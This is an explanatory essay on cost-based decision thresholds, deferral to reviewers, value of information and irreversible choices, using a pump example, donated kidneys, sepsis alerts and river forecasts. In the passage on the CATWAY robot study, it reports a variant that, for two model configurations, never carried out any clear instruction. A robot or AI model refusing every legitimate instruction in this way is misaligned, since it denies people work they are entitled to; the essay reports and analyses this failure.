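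A single accuracy figure can mislead for the same reason. One specialist never misses a fault but condemns 60% of sound pumps, and is right about 59% of flagged pumps. Another never condemns a sound pump but misses one fault in six, and is right about 95% of flagged pumps. Referring to the first specialist has an expected loss of £26,300, slightly better than shutting down unchecked, while referring to the second is worse than shutting down, at £29,300. An organisation choosing reviewers should record how often they make each kind of mistake.

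Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, use the formula above to calculate the cost of a reviewer's errors. They also prove that referral increases the number of correct decisions exactly when the reviewer is right more often than the AI on the referred cases. That test is too easy to pass here because the system is correct on 32% of flagged pumps. A specialist who tossed a coin would pass, but the expected loss from following the coin would be £81,400.

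In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer allowed for errors in the check, here a medical test. They derived a "testing" threshold, below which the doctor should neither test nor treat, and a "test-treatment" threshold, above which the doctor should treat without testing. Both depend on the test's reliability and its risks to the patient, and on the harms and benefits of treatment. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, on rural Burkina Faso, extends decision thresholds to whether to send a patient to a higher level of care.

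*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that if a test is free and harmless, its two thresholds follow from its likelihood ratios. The AI system is such a test. Its answer either multiplies or divides the odds of a fault by nine. Without a specialist, the answer can therefore move the odds across the threshold of 1 to 9 only if they start between 1 to 81 and 1 to 1, which means that between 1.2% and 50% of the plant's pumps are faulty. Outside that range, the plant gains nothing by consulting the system.

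These formulas treat a test as a yes-or-no answer with fixed error rates. In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan objects that many tests give a graded result, and that the best cutoff depends on how likely the disease was before the test. The same applies to a specialist who measures the temperature of a pump's bearing. If the pump was probably sound, only a very hot bearing justifies stopping it, but if the pump was already suspect, a slightly warm one is enough. A calculation that fixes the cutoff in advance undervalues the check and therefore recommends too little checking, so the specialist should report the temperature as well as the verdict.

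### When the price of referral depends on the state

Y. Y. Yao's theory of three-way decisions, which grew out of work on classifying objects from incomplete information, divides cases into acceptance, rejection and a boundary region where the decision-maker defers. According to the University of Regina's *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)*, its two thresholds represent how much wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection a decision-maker will tolerate, and they come from the costs. Yao assigns a loss to each of the three actions in each of two states, so there are six losses in all. In the pump's terms, if *D*<sub>F</sub> is the loss from referring a faulty pump and *D*<sub>S</sub> the loss from referring a sound one, and correct decisions lose nothing, the thresholds are

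upper: (*C*<sub>FA</sub> − *D*<sub>S</sub>) / (*C*<sub>FA</sub> − *D*<sub>S</sub> + *D*<sub>F</sub>)

lower: *D*<sub>S</sub> / (*D*<sub>S</sub> + *C*<sub>M</sub> − *D*<sub>F</sub>).

If both referral losses are £10,000, the thresholds are the familiar 75% and 2.8%. But if a sound pump takes the specialist an hour, while a faulty one has to be taken apart at a total cost of £30,000, the upper threshold drops to 50% and the lower one barely moves. Assuming a flat £10,000 fee would therefore mean referring pumps with a 60% chance of a fault, even though the inspection would cost more than it was worth.

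*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) uses three-way decisions to control a robot that can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The instruction may be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. The loss is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction and 4 for refusing a clear one. Asking has a loss of 1 if the instruction was clear but 2 if it was unsafe, because a person who insists may lead the robot to carry it out. When the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot should execute it if the chance that it is clear exceeds about 95%, refuse if the chance is below 40%, and ask in between. When the doubt is between clear and infeasible, it should execute above 67% and refuse below 25%, so a single confidence cut-off could not produce both rules.

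Derner tested the method on written instructions, using three small language models. The method executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions. On household tasks, its average loss was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57–0.83 for a direct prompt, a prompt that stated the losses, and an unguarded agent. When Derner applied it to other kinds of robot without adjusting it, its loss was significantly lower in only about half of the comparisons, though never significantly higher. It also needs eleven model outputs for each decision instead of one.

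The tests showed that a threshold rule can fail when many instructions receive the same probability. This happened in a simpler version that estimated the probabilities only from a vote among ten answers by the same model, because the ten answers were often unanimous. For two of the six model configurations, the shared probability was below the threshold for executing, so the robot never carried out a clear instruction. Derner avoided this by adding the model's graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk, which distinguished instructions that had received the same probability from the vote.

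### When there are too few reviewers

A plant may have more pumps in the referral band than its specialist can visit. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) shows that if all errors were equally harmful and the specialist never erred, the specialist should check the pumps whose chance of a fault is closest to 50%. When some errors are more harmful than others, the plant should instead rank pumps by how much referring each one would reduce the expected loss, compared with the better of running and stopping it.

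| Chance of a fault | Better choice without a check | Its expected loss | Saving from a perfect check | Saving if the specialist is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Keep running | £14,400 | £4,400 | −£900 |
| 10% | Either | £36,000 | £26,000 | £18,800 |
| 32% | Shut down | £27,100 | £17,100 | £2,900 |
| 50% | Shut down | £20,000 | £10,000 | −£10,000 |

A specialist with time for only one visit should go to the pump at 10%, even though the pump at 50% is the most uncertain. The engineer should stop the pump at 50% without waiting for a visit, because a needless shutdown is a much less serious mistake than leaving a faulty pump running. If the specialist is wrong one time in ten, visiting the pump at 50% does more harm than good, even when the specialist has nothing else to do.

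Yu and colleagues prove that this ranking is optimal when referring one case has no effect on the others. Each additional review then saves no more than the one before, so a manager can judge whether to pay for more capacity by looking at the highest-ranked case still waiting. The proof does not apply directly to a queue like the one Saketos and colleagues modelled, because each referral also delays the cases behind it.

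Their own example is a system that predicts whether the Columbia River in the north-western United States will be warmer than 18°C, which can harm migrating salmon. They assign a loss of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review, and stress that these figures are only illustrative. With these figures, a reviewer who never makes mistakes should check a "safe" forecast if it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but a "warm" forecast only if that chance exceeds 33%. Reviewing a "safe" forecast with a 5% chance of error reduces the average loss by 4 units, while reviewing a "warm" forecast with a 50% chance of error reduces it by only half a unit.

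They compared several policies on 1,208 days from 2015 onwards, with simulated reviewers who never erred. With no review and a cut-off at 50%, the system's decisions cost about 2.6 units a day. Adjusting the cut-off to suit the costs reduced this to 0.596, still without review. Adding reviews by Chow's rule, based on the system's own confidence, reduced it further to 0.416. A separate model, trained to predict the system's errors, ranked them slightly better than the system's confidence did, but using it resulted in a cost of 0.567 and sent 44% of days for review, compared with 31% under Chow's rule. Most of the improvement therefore came from adjusting the cut-off, which requires no reviewers and no second model.

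The comparison also shows how easily a poor baseline can make a review process look better than it is. When reviewers were right only 70% of the time, a policy that allowed for their mistakes cost 1.563 a day, compared with 2.6 for the unadjusted system. Moving the cut-off and using no reviewers would have cost 0.596.

Reviewers are essential when the AI's probabilities are worthless. Yu and colleagues applied the Columbia River system to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 34–83% of days. Chow's rule referred only 8–36% of days, because the system was confident even when it was wrong. A separate check for conditions unlike the training data flagged every day at all ten stations for review. At eight stations this policy had the lowest cost, assuming an unlimited number of perfect reviewers. Referring everything makes sense as a temporary measure at a new site, but it would immediately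 exhaust most organisations' review capacity, and the AI would contribute nothing.

### Which donated kidneys to refer

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) applies thresholds and referral to a choice with more at stake. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States in 2023 never reached a patient. The organisation handling a kidney offers it to compatible patients one after another, in an order set by national rules, while the kidney deteriorates. If the organisation expects this to take too long, it can place the kidney out of sequence. That may save the organ, but it passes over patients with a stronger claim.

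The researchers trained models to estimate the chance *p* that somebody would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They assigned a loss of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in sequence and 0.5 to taking an easily placed one out. Keeping a kidney in sequence then has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, and taking it out has an expected loss of 0.5*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 2/3, so a kidney should leave the sequence if its chance of early acceptance is below two-thirds. The pump's formula gives the same threshold, with taking the kidney out as the action. It is worthwhile once the chance that the kidney is hard to place exceeds 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one-third.

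The system, which the researchers call the Arbitrator, acts only if a whole 99% confidence interval for *p*, not just a single estimate, lies on one side of two-thirds. The intervals come from two models that group kidneys by readable criteria, such as the donor's creatinine level. One model is a single decision tree, and the other is a set of 80 rules drawn from a large collection of trees. Each interval reflects how often kidneys in the same group, from a separate set of records, were accepted early. For one group, the tree's interval ran from 50% to 66%, below the threshold, so the tree recommended leaving the sequence. For another, the interval ran from 49% to 71%, which includes the threshold, so the tree abstained. The Arbitrator follows a recommendation if both models make it, or if one makes it and the other abstains. It defers if both abstain or if they make opposite recommendations.

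Of 21,574 test kidneys, the Arbitrator resolved 93.5% and deferred 6.5%. The researchers used XGBoost, a more complex model whose reasoning is hard to inspect, instead of human experts to decide the deferred cases. They also ran XGBoost on all the other kidneys for comparison.

| Verdicts of the two models | Kidneys | Average cost, Arbitrator | Average cost, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reached the same one | 17,121 (79.4%) | 0.114 | 0.108 |
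| Only one reached a verdict | 3,060 (14.2%) | 0.278 | 0.223 |
| Both abstained, or they conflicted | 1,393 (6.5%) | Deferred | 0.202 |

XGBoost's predictions were correct for 70% of the deferred kidneys, compared with 85% of those on which the two simpler models agreed, so the Arbitrator did pick out difficult cases. The study gives no evidence on whether human experts would do better or worse than 70%.

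Decisions made by one model alone cost the most. Referring these 3,060 kidneys to XGBoost as well would have lowered the average cost across all kidneys from 0.143 to 0.135, but raised the share deferred to 20.6%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a review, which the study leaves out. Dividing the saving by the number of extra reviews, as Singh and colleagues do, gives about 0.055 per review. The extra reviews would therefore be worthwhile only if each cost less than about a twentieth as much as leaving a hard-to-place kidney in sequence, and only if the reviewers did as well as XGBoost.

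The interval rule defers when a better estimate of *p* might change the choice, whereas the referral band refers when finding out the state of the particular case is worth the fee. Suppose that years of records had established that flagged pumps have almost exactly a 32% chance of a fault. The interval would be very narrow and entirely above 10%, so the interval rule would shut the pump down, yet a perfect £10,000 check would still save £17,100. The rule may also defer when a review costs more than it could save, because an interval can straddle the threshold when both options have similar expected losses. The interval rule is a sensible safeguard against acting on thin data, but it does not determine how many reviews are worth buying. The number of referrals depends partly on whether the interval is set at 99% or, say, 95%, a choice unrelated to what a review costs.

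The test was also retrospective. It used records from 2016–2019 and from 2023 to mid-2025, and did not affect how any kidney was placed. Pollack and colleagues report that the Arbitrator would have sent 1,920 of 2,738 discarded kidneys of reasonable quality (70.1%) out of sequence, and estimate that it would have flagged about 3,700 of the 8,418 kidneys that went unused in 2023. These kidneys might have been saved. But to study the normal sequence, the researchers had removed donors whose records showed out-of-sequence placement, so the data contain no outcomes for the action that the Arbitrator recommends. The Arbitrator's error rates imply that it would also have taken about 2,400 of the 14,127 easily placed test kidneys out of sequence for no benefit, each time passing over patients who were ahead in the queue.

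The share of kidneys accepted early fell from 72% in 2016–2019 to 58% in 2023–2025. The researchers divided donors at random between training and testing, so both sets contained old and new cases. The test results therefore give no direct evidence of how the rules would perform in later years.

Since the models learned from what transplant teams had accepted, they may also have learned outdated habits. The researchers had an AI agent compare the 113 rules behind the resolved cases with the medical literature. The agent recommended keeping 62, sending 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of those eight concerned donors with acute kidney injury, because recent studies suggest that such kidneys need not fare worse after transplant. The researchers present this as a proof of concept, and clinicians would still have to review the rules. A committee could manage that,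 though it could not manage to check all 21,574 kidneys. If clinicians accepted the agent's advice, 81% of the test kidneys would remain eligible for automatic decisions.

### Finding where the choice flips

Pollack and colleagues chose the cost of 0.5 themselves, and someone who cared more about the order of the queue would choose a higher one. They therefore repeated the analysis with seven costs from 0.1 to 9, which lowered the threshold from 91% to 10%. Deferrals were most common when the two errors had about the same cost. Yu and colleagues varied the cost of a missed warm day from 1 to 500 and found that review with their error-predicting model began to outperform the unadjusted system at a cost between 5 and 10. Derner tried ten other loss tables. Raising the cost of executing an unsafe instruction from 20 to 100 raises the threshold for executing from 95% to 99%, and lowering the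 cost to 5 reduces the threshold to 75%.

This is sensitivity analysis, and an engineer can do it with a calculator by changing one input at a time until a different option becomes the best. If the specialist is right 95% of the time, referring a flagged pump has an expected loss of £17,100, which is £10,000 less than the expected loss from shutting it down.

| Input | Current figure | The best choice becomes |
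|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault | 32% | Keep running below 3.5%; shut down above 50% |
| Loss from a false alarm | £40,000 | Shut down below £24,500 |
| Loss from a miss | £360,000 | Keep running below £37,200; shut down above £982,000 |
| Price of the check | £10,000 | Shut down above £20,000 |
| Specialist's accuracy | 95% | Shut down below 88% |

Referral is the best choice across the plant manager's whole range for the cost of a missed fault, from £200,000 to £600,000. Above £982,000, it is safer to stop the pump, because a miss is then so expensive that even a specialist who errs one time in twenty is too risky to rely on.

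Changing one input at a time can make a choice look more robust than it is. Referral would still be best if the check cost £16,000, or if the specialist were right only 92% of the time. If both were true, referral's expected loss would be £27,400 and the engineer should shut the pump down. The analyst should therefore also try the least favourable figures that are believable together, especially when they have a common cause. For example, a shortage of good specialists would probably raise the price of a check and lower its quality.

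How far an input has passed the flip point also matters, because the options have equal expected losses there and differ only slightly nearby. If the specialist turned out to be right 86% of the time, referring a flagged pump would lose about £2,900 more than stopping it, while keeping it running would lose £88,600 more. An engineer who is unsure whether to refer or shut down can therefore choose quickly, provided that keeping the pump running is clearly ruled out.

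The specialist's accuracy is the figure most worth investigating here, because a drop of seven percentage points would change the choice and the plant has probably never measured it. Comparing 100 of the specialist's past findings with the pumps' actual condition would help a lot. Five mistakes would put the error rate between about 2% and 11%, just below the 12% that the plant can tolerate.

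## When waiting is worth its cost

Measuring the specialist's accuracy would take time and money, as would any other way of learning more before a decision. The most an engineer should spend on learning more is the *value of information*, which is the fall in expected loss from learning something before choosing.

*Perfect information* would reveal for certain whether the pump is faulty. For a flagged pump, it would remove the £27,100 expected loss from shutting down, so no check on that pump can be worth more than that.

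Real checks give *imperfect information*. If *L*(*a*) is the loss from action *a* and *r* is whatever the check reports, the value of the check is

min<sub>*a*</sub> E[*L*(*a*)] − E<sub>*r*</sub>[min<sub>*a*</sub> E[*L*(*a*) | *r*]].

The first term is the expected loss from the best choice today. The second is the expected loss from the best choice after each possible report, averaged over the reports. If the specialist is right 95% of the time, referring a flagged pump has an expected loss of £17,100, made up of the £10,000 fee and £7,100 from the specialist's mistakes. The check is therefore worth £27,100 − £7,100 = £20,000 before the fee.

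Information that cannot change the choice is worth nothing. Suppose the maintenance log would show the pump's age, and the chance of a fault is 50% for an old pump and 20% for a new one. Stopping is worthwhile above 10%, so the engineer would stop the pump either way and has no reason to check the log. At the plant with a standby pump, stopping is worthwhile only above 40%. The same log is worth about £4,000 there, because the engineer would stop an old pump and leave a new one running.

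### When the answer takes time

Suppose the specialist is always right but can't come until tomorrow, and the pump keeps running until then. Let *q* be the chance that a faulty pump fails before the specialist arrives. If the pump fails in that time, the plant loses the full £360,000 and still pays the fee.

Shut down now: £27,100

Wait for the check: £10,000 + 0.32 × *q* × £360,000 = £10,000 + £115,700*q*

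The two are equal when *q* = £17,100 / £115,700, or about 15%, so waiting is better than an immediate shutdown only if the chance of failure is below that. If the specialist is right 95% of the time, the limit drops to about 9%, because the specialist's mistakes reduce the saving.

The limit also determines how long a check can take. If a faulty pump has a 5% chance of failing each day, it has a 14% chance of failing within three days and a 19% chance within four. A perfect check is narrowly worth waiting for if it takes three days, but not if it takes four.

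The limit is different for a pump that the engineer would otherwise leave running. With a 5% chance of a fault, the expected loss is £18,000 if the pump runs unchecked and £10,000 + £18,000*q* if it is checked tomorrow. Waiting for the check is therefore worthwhile if *q* is no more than 44%. Delay makes the check less useful but adds no danger, because a pump that fails tonight would have failed without the check too.

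### When one choice cannot be undone

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that comparing a permanent action with a reversible one by their average results, as estimated today, favours the permanent action too much. If better information is coming, the decision-maker can use it after a reversible action but not after a permanent one, and the comparison leaves out this advantage. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the same idea for business investment in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, summarises the resulting rule that a firm facing an irreversible investment and an uncertain return should usually demand more than a small expected profit before it commits.

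Suppose an AI system recommends that the plant permanently seal an old borehole. Keeping it open would cost £20,000 for the coming year and a total of £100,000 for all later years. In a year, the plant will learn whether the authorities have renewed its licence to draw river water. There is a 30% chance they will cut the licence, in which case the borehole would be worth £300,000 from then on. Otherwise it is worth nothing.

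| | Licence renewed (70%) | Licence cut (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal now | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Keep permanently | −£120,000 | +£180,000 | −£30,000 |
| Keep for a year, then decide | −£20,000 | +£180,000 | +£40,000 |

A manager who considers only the first two rows will seal the borehole. The third row is better than either, because the plant pays for one year's upkeep and commits to the rest only if it needs the water.

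Waiting is better only if the plant expects to learn something about the licence. Otherwise it would pay £20,000 and then seal the borehole anyway. Sealing must also be expensive to reverse. If the plant could reopen a sealed borehole for less than about £67,000, it should seal now and reopen if necessary. It should also seal at once if the coming year's upkeep were more than £60,000. Tewari cites the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal, who warn that not every decision taken in stages is an option of this kind. The decision-maker must have a real right to act later, a limited loss in the meantime and a real choice still to make.

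Doing nothing keeps options open with the borehole, but with the flagged pump, stopping it does, because the engineer can restart it tomorrow but can't undo a flood. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to stop the pump first and investigate afterwards. Suppose that stopping a sound pump for one day loses £15,000, compared with £40,000 for the full shutdown. Stopping the pump for the day while the specialist looks at it has an expected loss of £10,000 + 0.68 × £15,000, or about £20,200. That is better than the full shutdown, and it is also better than checking the pump while it runs if *q* is above about 9%.

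### What delay costs after a sepsis alert

The engineer's *q* is invented, but hospitals have tried to measure something like it for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors treat with antibiotics and fluids. A doctor can stop antibiotics that turn out to be unnecessary but cannot reverse a death, so waiting is again the choice whose harm may be permanent.

TREWS, a machine-learning system, monitors hospital patients and alerts staff to possible sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that it raised 31,591 alerts over 469,419 hospital encounters. Staff entered an evaluation of 53% of the alerts within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed 38% of the evaluated alerts as sepsis. A doctor who receives an alert is therefore in much the same position as the engineer with a flagged pump.

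The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* covers the best-known study of the response to these alerts, by Adams and colleagues in 2022. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals, and the researchers analysed 6,877 with sepsis whom it had identified before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. If the speed of the response caused all of that difference, a slow response would lead to about one extra death for every 30 patients with sepsis.

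The faster response may not have caused all of the difference in survival. Nobody assigned patients to a fast or a slow response, and a patient with an obvious infection is easier both to diagnose and to save. Rhee, Train and colleagues (2025) show how much this can matter in *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*. They studied 590 patients at four American hospitals, 57% of whom had received a standard bundle of sepsis tests and treatments on time. In a simple comparison, those patients had 40% lower odds of dying than the others. But the others had more often arrived in septic shock, confused or without a fever, or had needed an urgent procedure such as intubation.

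| Adjusted for | Odds of death with the full bundle, relative to without |
|---|---|
| None of the patient characteristics below | 0.60 |
| Age, other illnesses and similar background | 0.71 |
| Also the source of infection | 0.71 |
| Also how ill the patient was | 0.86 |
| Also complications that clinicians found by reading the notes | 1.08 |

The apparent benefit disappeared, and the last step depended on details that hospital databases rarely record. The final estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.91), so the bundle may still save lives. Rhee and colleagues also studied a whole package of care, not the response to an AI alert. Still, the same doubt applies to the TREWS comparison.

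Another bias works in the opposite direction. Doctors treat the sickest patients at once, and many of them die, which makes fast treatment look worse than it is. *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock*, a study of one hospital's records, found that the risk of death rose more steeply once antibiotics were delayed beyond about three hours. The study could not match fast-treated patients with similar slow-treated ones, because the sickest patients almost never waited.

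Randomised trials avoid both problems, but so far they have mostly shown that alerts change what staff do. In one trial of 598 emergency patients, described in the same review, an automatic warning and a message to a pharmacist cut the typical time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. In a Thai trial of a machine-learning alert, the share of patients treated within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, though the typical time fell by only four minutes. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* randomised 1,377 patients and found that paging doctors raised the share who received the full bundle from 17.1% to 22.7%. The death rate was 8.4% with paging and 8.3% without, but the trial was too small to detect a realistic effect on mortality.

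The largest published trial is SCREEN, which Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*. It covered 60,055 patients on 45 wards, which switched on an alert in stages. The alert used a simple clinical score, not AI. Crude death rates with and without it were almost the same, at 3.2% and 3.1%, according to Critical Care Reviews, but after adjustment the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert. Adjustment matters a great deal here because most observations with the alert came later than those without it, and hospitals change over time. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) also reports more kidney replacement therapy with the alert and more infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that often takes hold after antibiotics.

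Two newer studies of AI warnings found fewer deaths but did not randomise patients. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports that deaths among patients with sepsis fell from 9.8% to 6.7% in Korean hospitals that introduced a system in stages. Staff stepped up antibiotics 2.6 hours sooner on average, but that difference could easily have been due to chance, so it is unclear whether speed explains the improvement. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* describes a before-and-after study of 23,132 high-risk patients in New Jersey. Deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after a system began alerting rapid response teams automatically. Columbia University has completed a trial with 25,668 participants, *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department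 Patients*, which compares alerts to nurses, prescribing clinicians and both, but does not appear to have published the results.

None of these trials randomised the delay itself, which would be hard to justify. They compared having an alert with not having one, and the alerts moved treatment forward by minutes, or by less than an hour. A hospital that wants to estimate the harm from waiting three hours after an alert still has to rely on the observational studies, and should use a wide range that includes a much smaller effect than the TREWS figure.

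### When advice discourages further checks

An AI recommendation can change how much further checking seems worthwhile to the engineer. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model a person who receives AI advice, decides how much more information to buy, and then acts. Even though this person is perfectly rational and understands the advice correctly, the final decisions can be worse on average than they would have been without the AI.

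In their example, 30% of patients have a mild illness, 60% have a condition that makes the treatment dangerous, and 10% are severely ill. Treatment scores +1 for a mild case, −3 for a dangerous one and +3 for a severe one, and withholding it scores 0. Without AI, the doctor pays for tests that reduce but do not remove the uncertainty. The AI identifies every severe case without error but cannot tell the mild cases from the dangerous ones. The model's formulas give the following results for 1,000 patients.

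| | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Severe (100 patients) | 86 | 100 |
| Mild (300 patients) | 133 | 0 |
| Dangerous to treat (600 patients) | 9 | 0 |
| Total score | 364 | 300 |

Before the AI was introduced, the chance of finding a severe case made testing worthwhile, and the tests also found many of the mild cases. Once the AI has found the severe cases, treatment would harm two-thirds of the remaining patients, and the gain from finding the mild cases is too small to justify testing. The doctor therefore stops testing and treats none of the remaining patients, which lowers the quality of the decisions by 17.6%.

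Whether this counts as harm depends on who bears the burden of testing. In the example, the doctor saves more on testing than is lost through worse decisions, so an organisation that bears both gains from the AI. The doctor's and patients' interests conflict when the doctor bears the effort of testing and the patients bear the consequences. The paper also gives an example with a different cost formula, in which the AI leaves the doctor worse off even after counting the savings.

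The pump example cannot show this effect because the pump has only two possible states, faulty or sound. Chen and colleagues prove that, with two states, advice never lowers the average quality of the final decision under the kind of information cost they assume. The advice can only raise or lower the engineer's estimate of the probability that the pump is faulty. With three or more states, advice can settle one question and remove the reason for investigating another. Engineers would face this problem if they also had to tell a worn seal from a blocked filter.

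Better advice does not necessarily fix this problem. If some advice is harmful in this way, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and then improves them. People can stop searching because they have partly informative advice, even when it is not good enough to replace what they would have found. This result is theoretical, and the example was built to produce it, so it does not show how often the problem occurs. An organisation can look for the problem by recording how many follow-up tests people order before and after they start to receive AI advice, and what the earlier tests found.

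### Postponing the whole system

An organisation faces a similar question about timing when it decides whether to install an AI system at all. Tewari models a firm that can deploy now, run a pilot, or wait a period and see how good AI has become. A firm's surplus from AI in each period is *Akm*, where *A* is the importance of the work, *k* is the firm's own ability to use AI, and *m* is the quality of the AI available. Full deployment has a one-off cost *I* that the firm cannot recover. With *M* for next period's quality, μ for its expected value and δ for the discount on later gains, the values of deploying and waiting are

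deploy: *Akm* − *I* + δ*A*(*k* + *d*)[*m* + ρ(μ − *m*)]

wait: δE[max(*AkM* − *I*, 0)].

*d* is what the firm learns by running the system, and ρ is the share of later improvement that the installed system can absorb without another costly rebuild. The second line takes a maximum because a firm that has waited can still decide not to buy. A pilot has the same form as waiting, except that the firm pays a small cost now and starts the next period with a higher *k*.

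In Tewari's main illustration, *A* and *m* are 1, *k* is 0.8, *I* is 2, *d* is 0.2 and δ is 0.95. If the firm expects AI quality to reach 1.8 and its system would absorb only 20% of the improvement, deploying is worth 0.8 − 2 + 0.95 × 1.16, or about −0.10.

| Expected quality of AI next period | Share of improvement absorbed | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 |
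| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

In the two rows at 20%, when expected quality rises from 1.8 to 2.4, the value of deploying rises by 0.114, waiting by 0.146 and the pilot by 0.609. Faster progress makes AI more valuable to the firm but also strengthens the case for postponing full deployment, because today's system would miss most of the improvement. The pilot gains the most because it prepares the firm to use whatever system arrives. A firm that only waited would buy if quality exceeded 2.5, while one that had run the pilot would buy above about 1.7.

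Waiting and running the pilot also become more valuable when the outcomes of future AI are more uncertain but have the same average, because the firm can take the good outcomes and decline the bad ones. The value of deploying now does not change.

The figures are illustrative, and Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI and may hold investments affected by the subject. The model also assumes that a flexible system costs no more than a rigid one and that the firm always learns a known amount from the pilot, whereas a real pilot may show that the system doesn't work. Most importantly for a plant, the argument for delay is weak when the system available now already prevents large losses. The pump system saves £3.4 million per 1,000 pumps compared with weekly inspection, and a plant that waits for a better one gives up that saving.

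### How to recognise a bad wait

Without a deadline, an engineer can keep waiting indefinitely even if they do the sums correctly every morning. If a faulty pump has a 5% chance of failing each day, waiting one day for a perfect check has an expected loss of about £15,800, compared with £27,100 for stopping the pump. If the specialist cancels, the same sum gives the same answer the next day. Over ten such days, a faulty pump has a 40% chance of failing. The mistake is to keep assuming that the specialist will come tomorrow. The engineer should set the last acceptable date at the start, and treat each cancellation as evidence that the next appointment may also be cancelled.

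Another bad sign is that nobody can name the information they are waiting for. "Let's see how it goes" usually means watching whether the pump fails. If a faulty pump has a 5% chance of failing each day, a day without a failure lowers the chance of a fault only from 32% to 31%, so the engineer would still stop the pump. Meanwhile, the day's delay adds about £5,800 to the expected loss. Waiting has no value if nobody can describe a report that would lead to a different choice.

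The plan also needs a default in case the information doesn't arrive. Without one, the pump keeps running, which is the worst of the engineer's choices. The default should normally be the best choice on current evidence, so for the flagged pump the instruction might be: "The specialist reports by nine tomorrow. If there is no report by then, shut the pump down." Tewari similarly argues that a pilot project becomes a permanent expense unless it has one stated condition for going ahead and another for giving up.

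Doctors have rules of this kind for suspected sepsis. InpharmD's *Provide a key summary of new updates of the Surviving Sepsis Guidelines* quotes the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's guidelines for children, which recommend antibiotics for suspected septic shock as soon as possible, ideally within an hour. For probable sepsis without shock, they suggest a "time-limited course of rapid investigation", followed by antibiotics as soon as possible if the results support the concern. Doctors have less time to investigate when they suspect shock because an hour's delay is more dangerous.

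## When the best average result is the wrong guide

Never shutting a pump down is the right decision 95% of the time, while following the AI system is right 90% of the time. But never shutting down loses an average of £18,000 per pump, compared with £5,600 for following the system. Accuracy gives the system's 95 needless shutdowns and 5 missed faults equal weight. Ranking the two policies by accuracy is correct only if a missed fault costs less than about 2.1 times as much as a needless shutdown, and at this plant it costs nine times as much.

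Average loss is a much better guide than accuracy, but it can still mislead if someone leaves a rare disaster out of the table, relies on an estimate that looks good only by chance, or treats connected decisions as separate.

### Choosing a model by accuracy

Companies often use a model as a *selective classifier*, which acts on the predictions it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and recomputing the value of machine learning models*, measure the value of such a model as

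V = (1 − ρ)(α − *k*(1 − α)),

where ρ is the share of cases passed to a person, α is the accuracy on the others, and *k* is how bad an error is compared with the gain from a correct prediction. Passing a case on scores 0, so a model with a negative value is worse than no model. A well-calibrated model should act only above a confidence of *k*/(*k* + 1), the same threshold as in Wang and colleagues' abstention tests, which is 80% when *k* is 4. When *k* is 0, the model should answer everything, and its value equals its accuracy. Choosing a model by accuracy therefore amounts to assuming that errors do no harm.

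The researchers compared several models on hate speech, clickbait and product reviews. For book reviews, the most accurate model was a leaderboard entry called multi-task tri-training. Logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, was almost four percentage points less accurate.

| | Accuracy | Value at *k* = 1 | Value at *k* = 4 | Value at *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tri-training | 74.2% | 0.484 | −0.160 | −1.215 |
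| Logistic regression | 70.4% | 0.408 | 0.102 | 0.015 |

Tri-training was overconfident. At *k* = 4 it acted only when its confidence was at least 80%, and the negative value means that fewer than 80% of those predictions were right. Recalibrating the models' confidence removed nearly all the negative values and left their accuracy almost unchanged. The best model still depended on *k*, and for product reviews logistic regression was best when the penalty for errors was very high.

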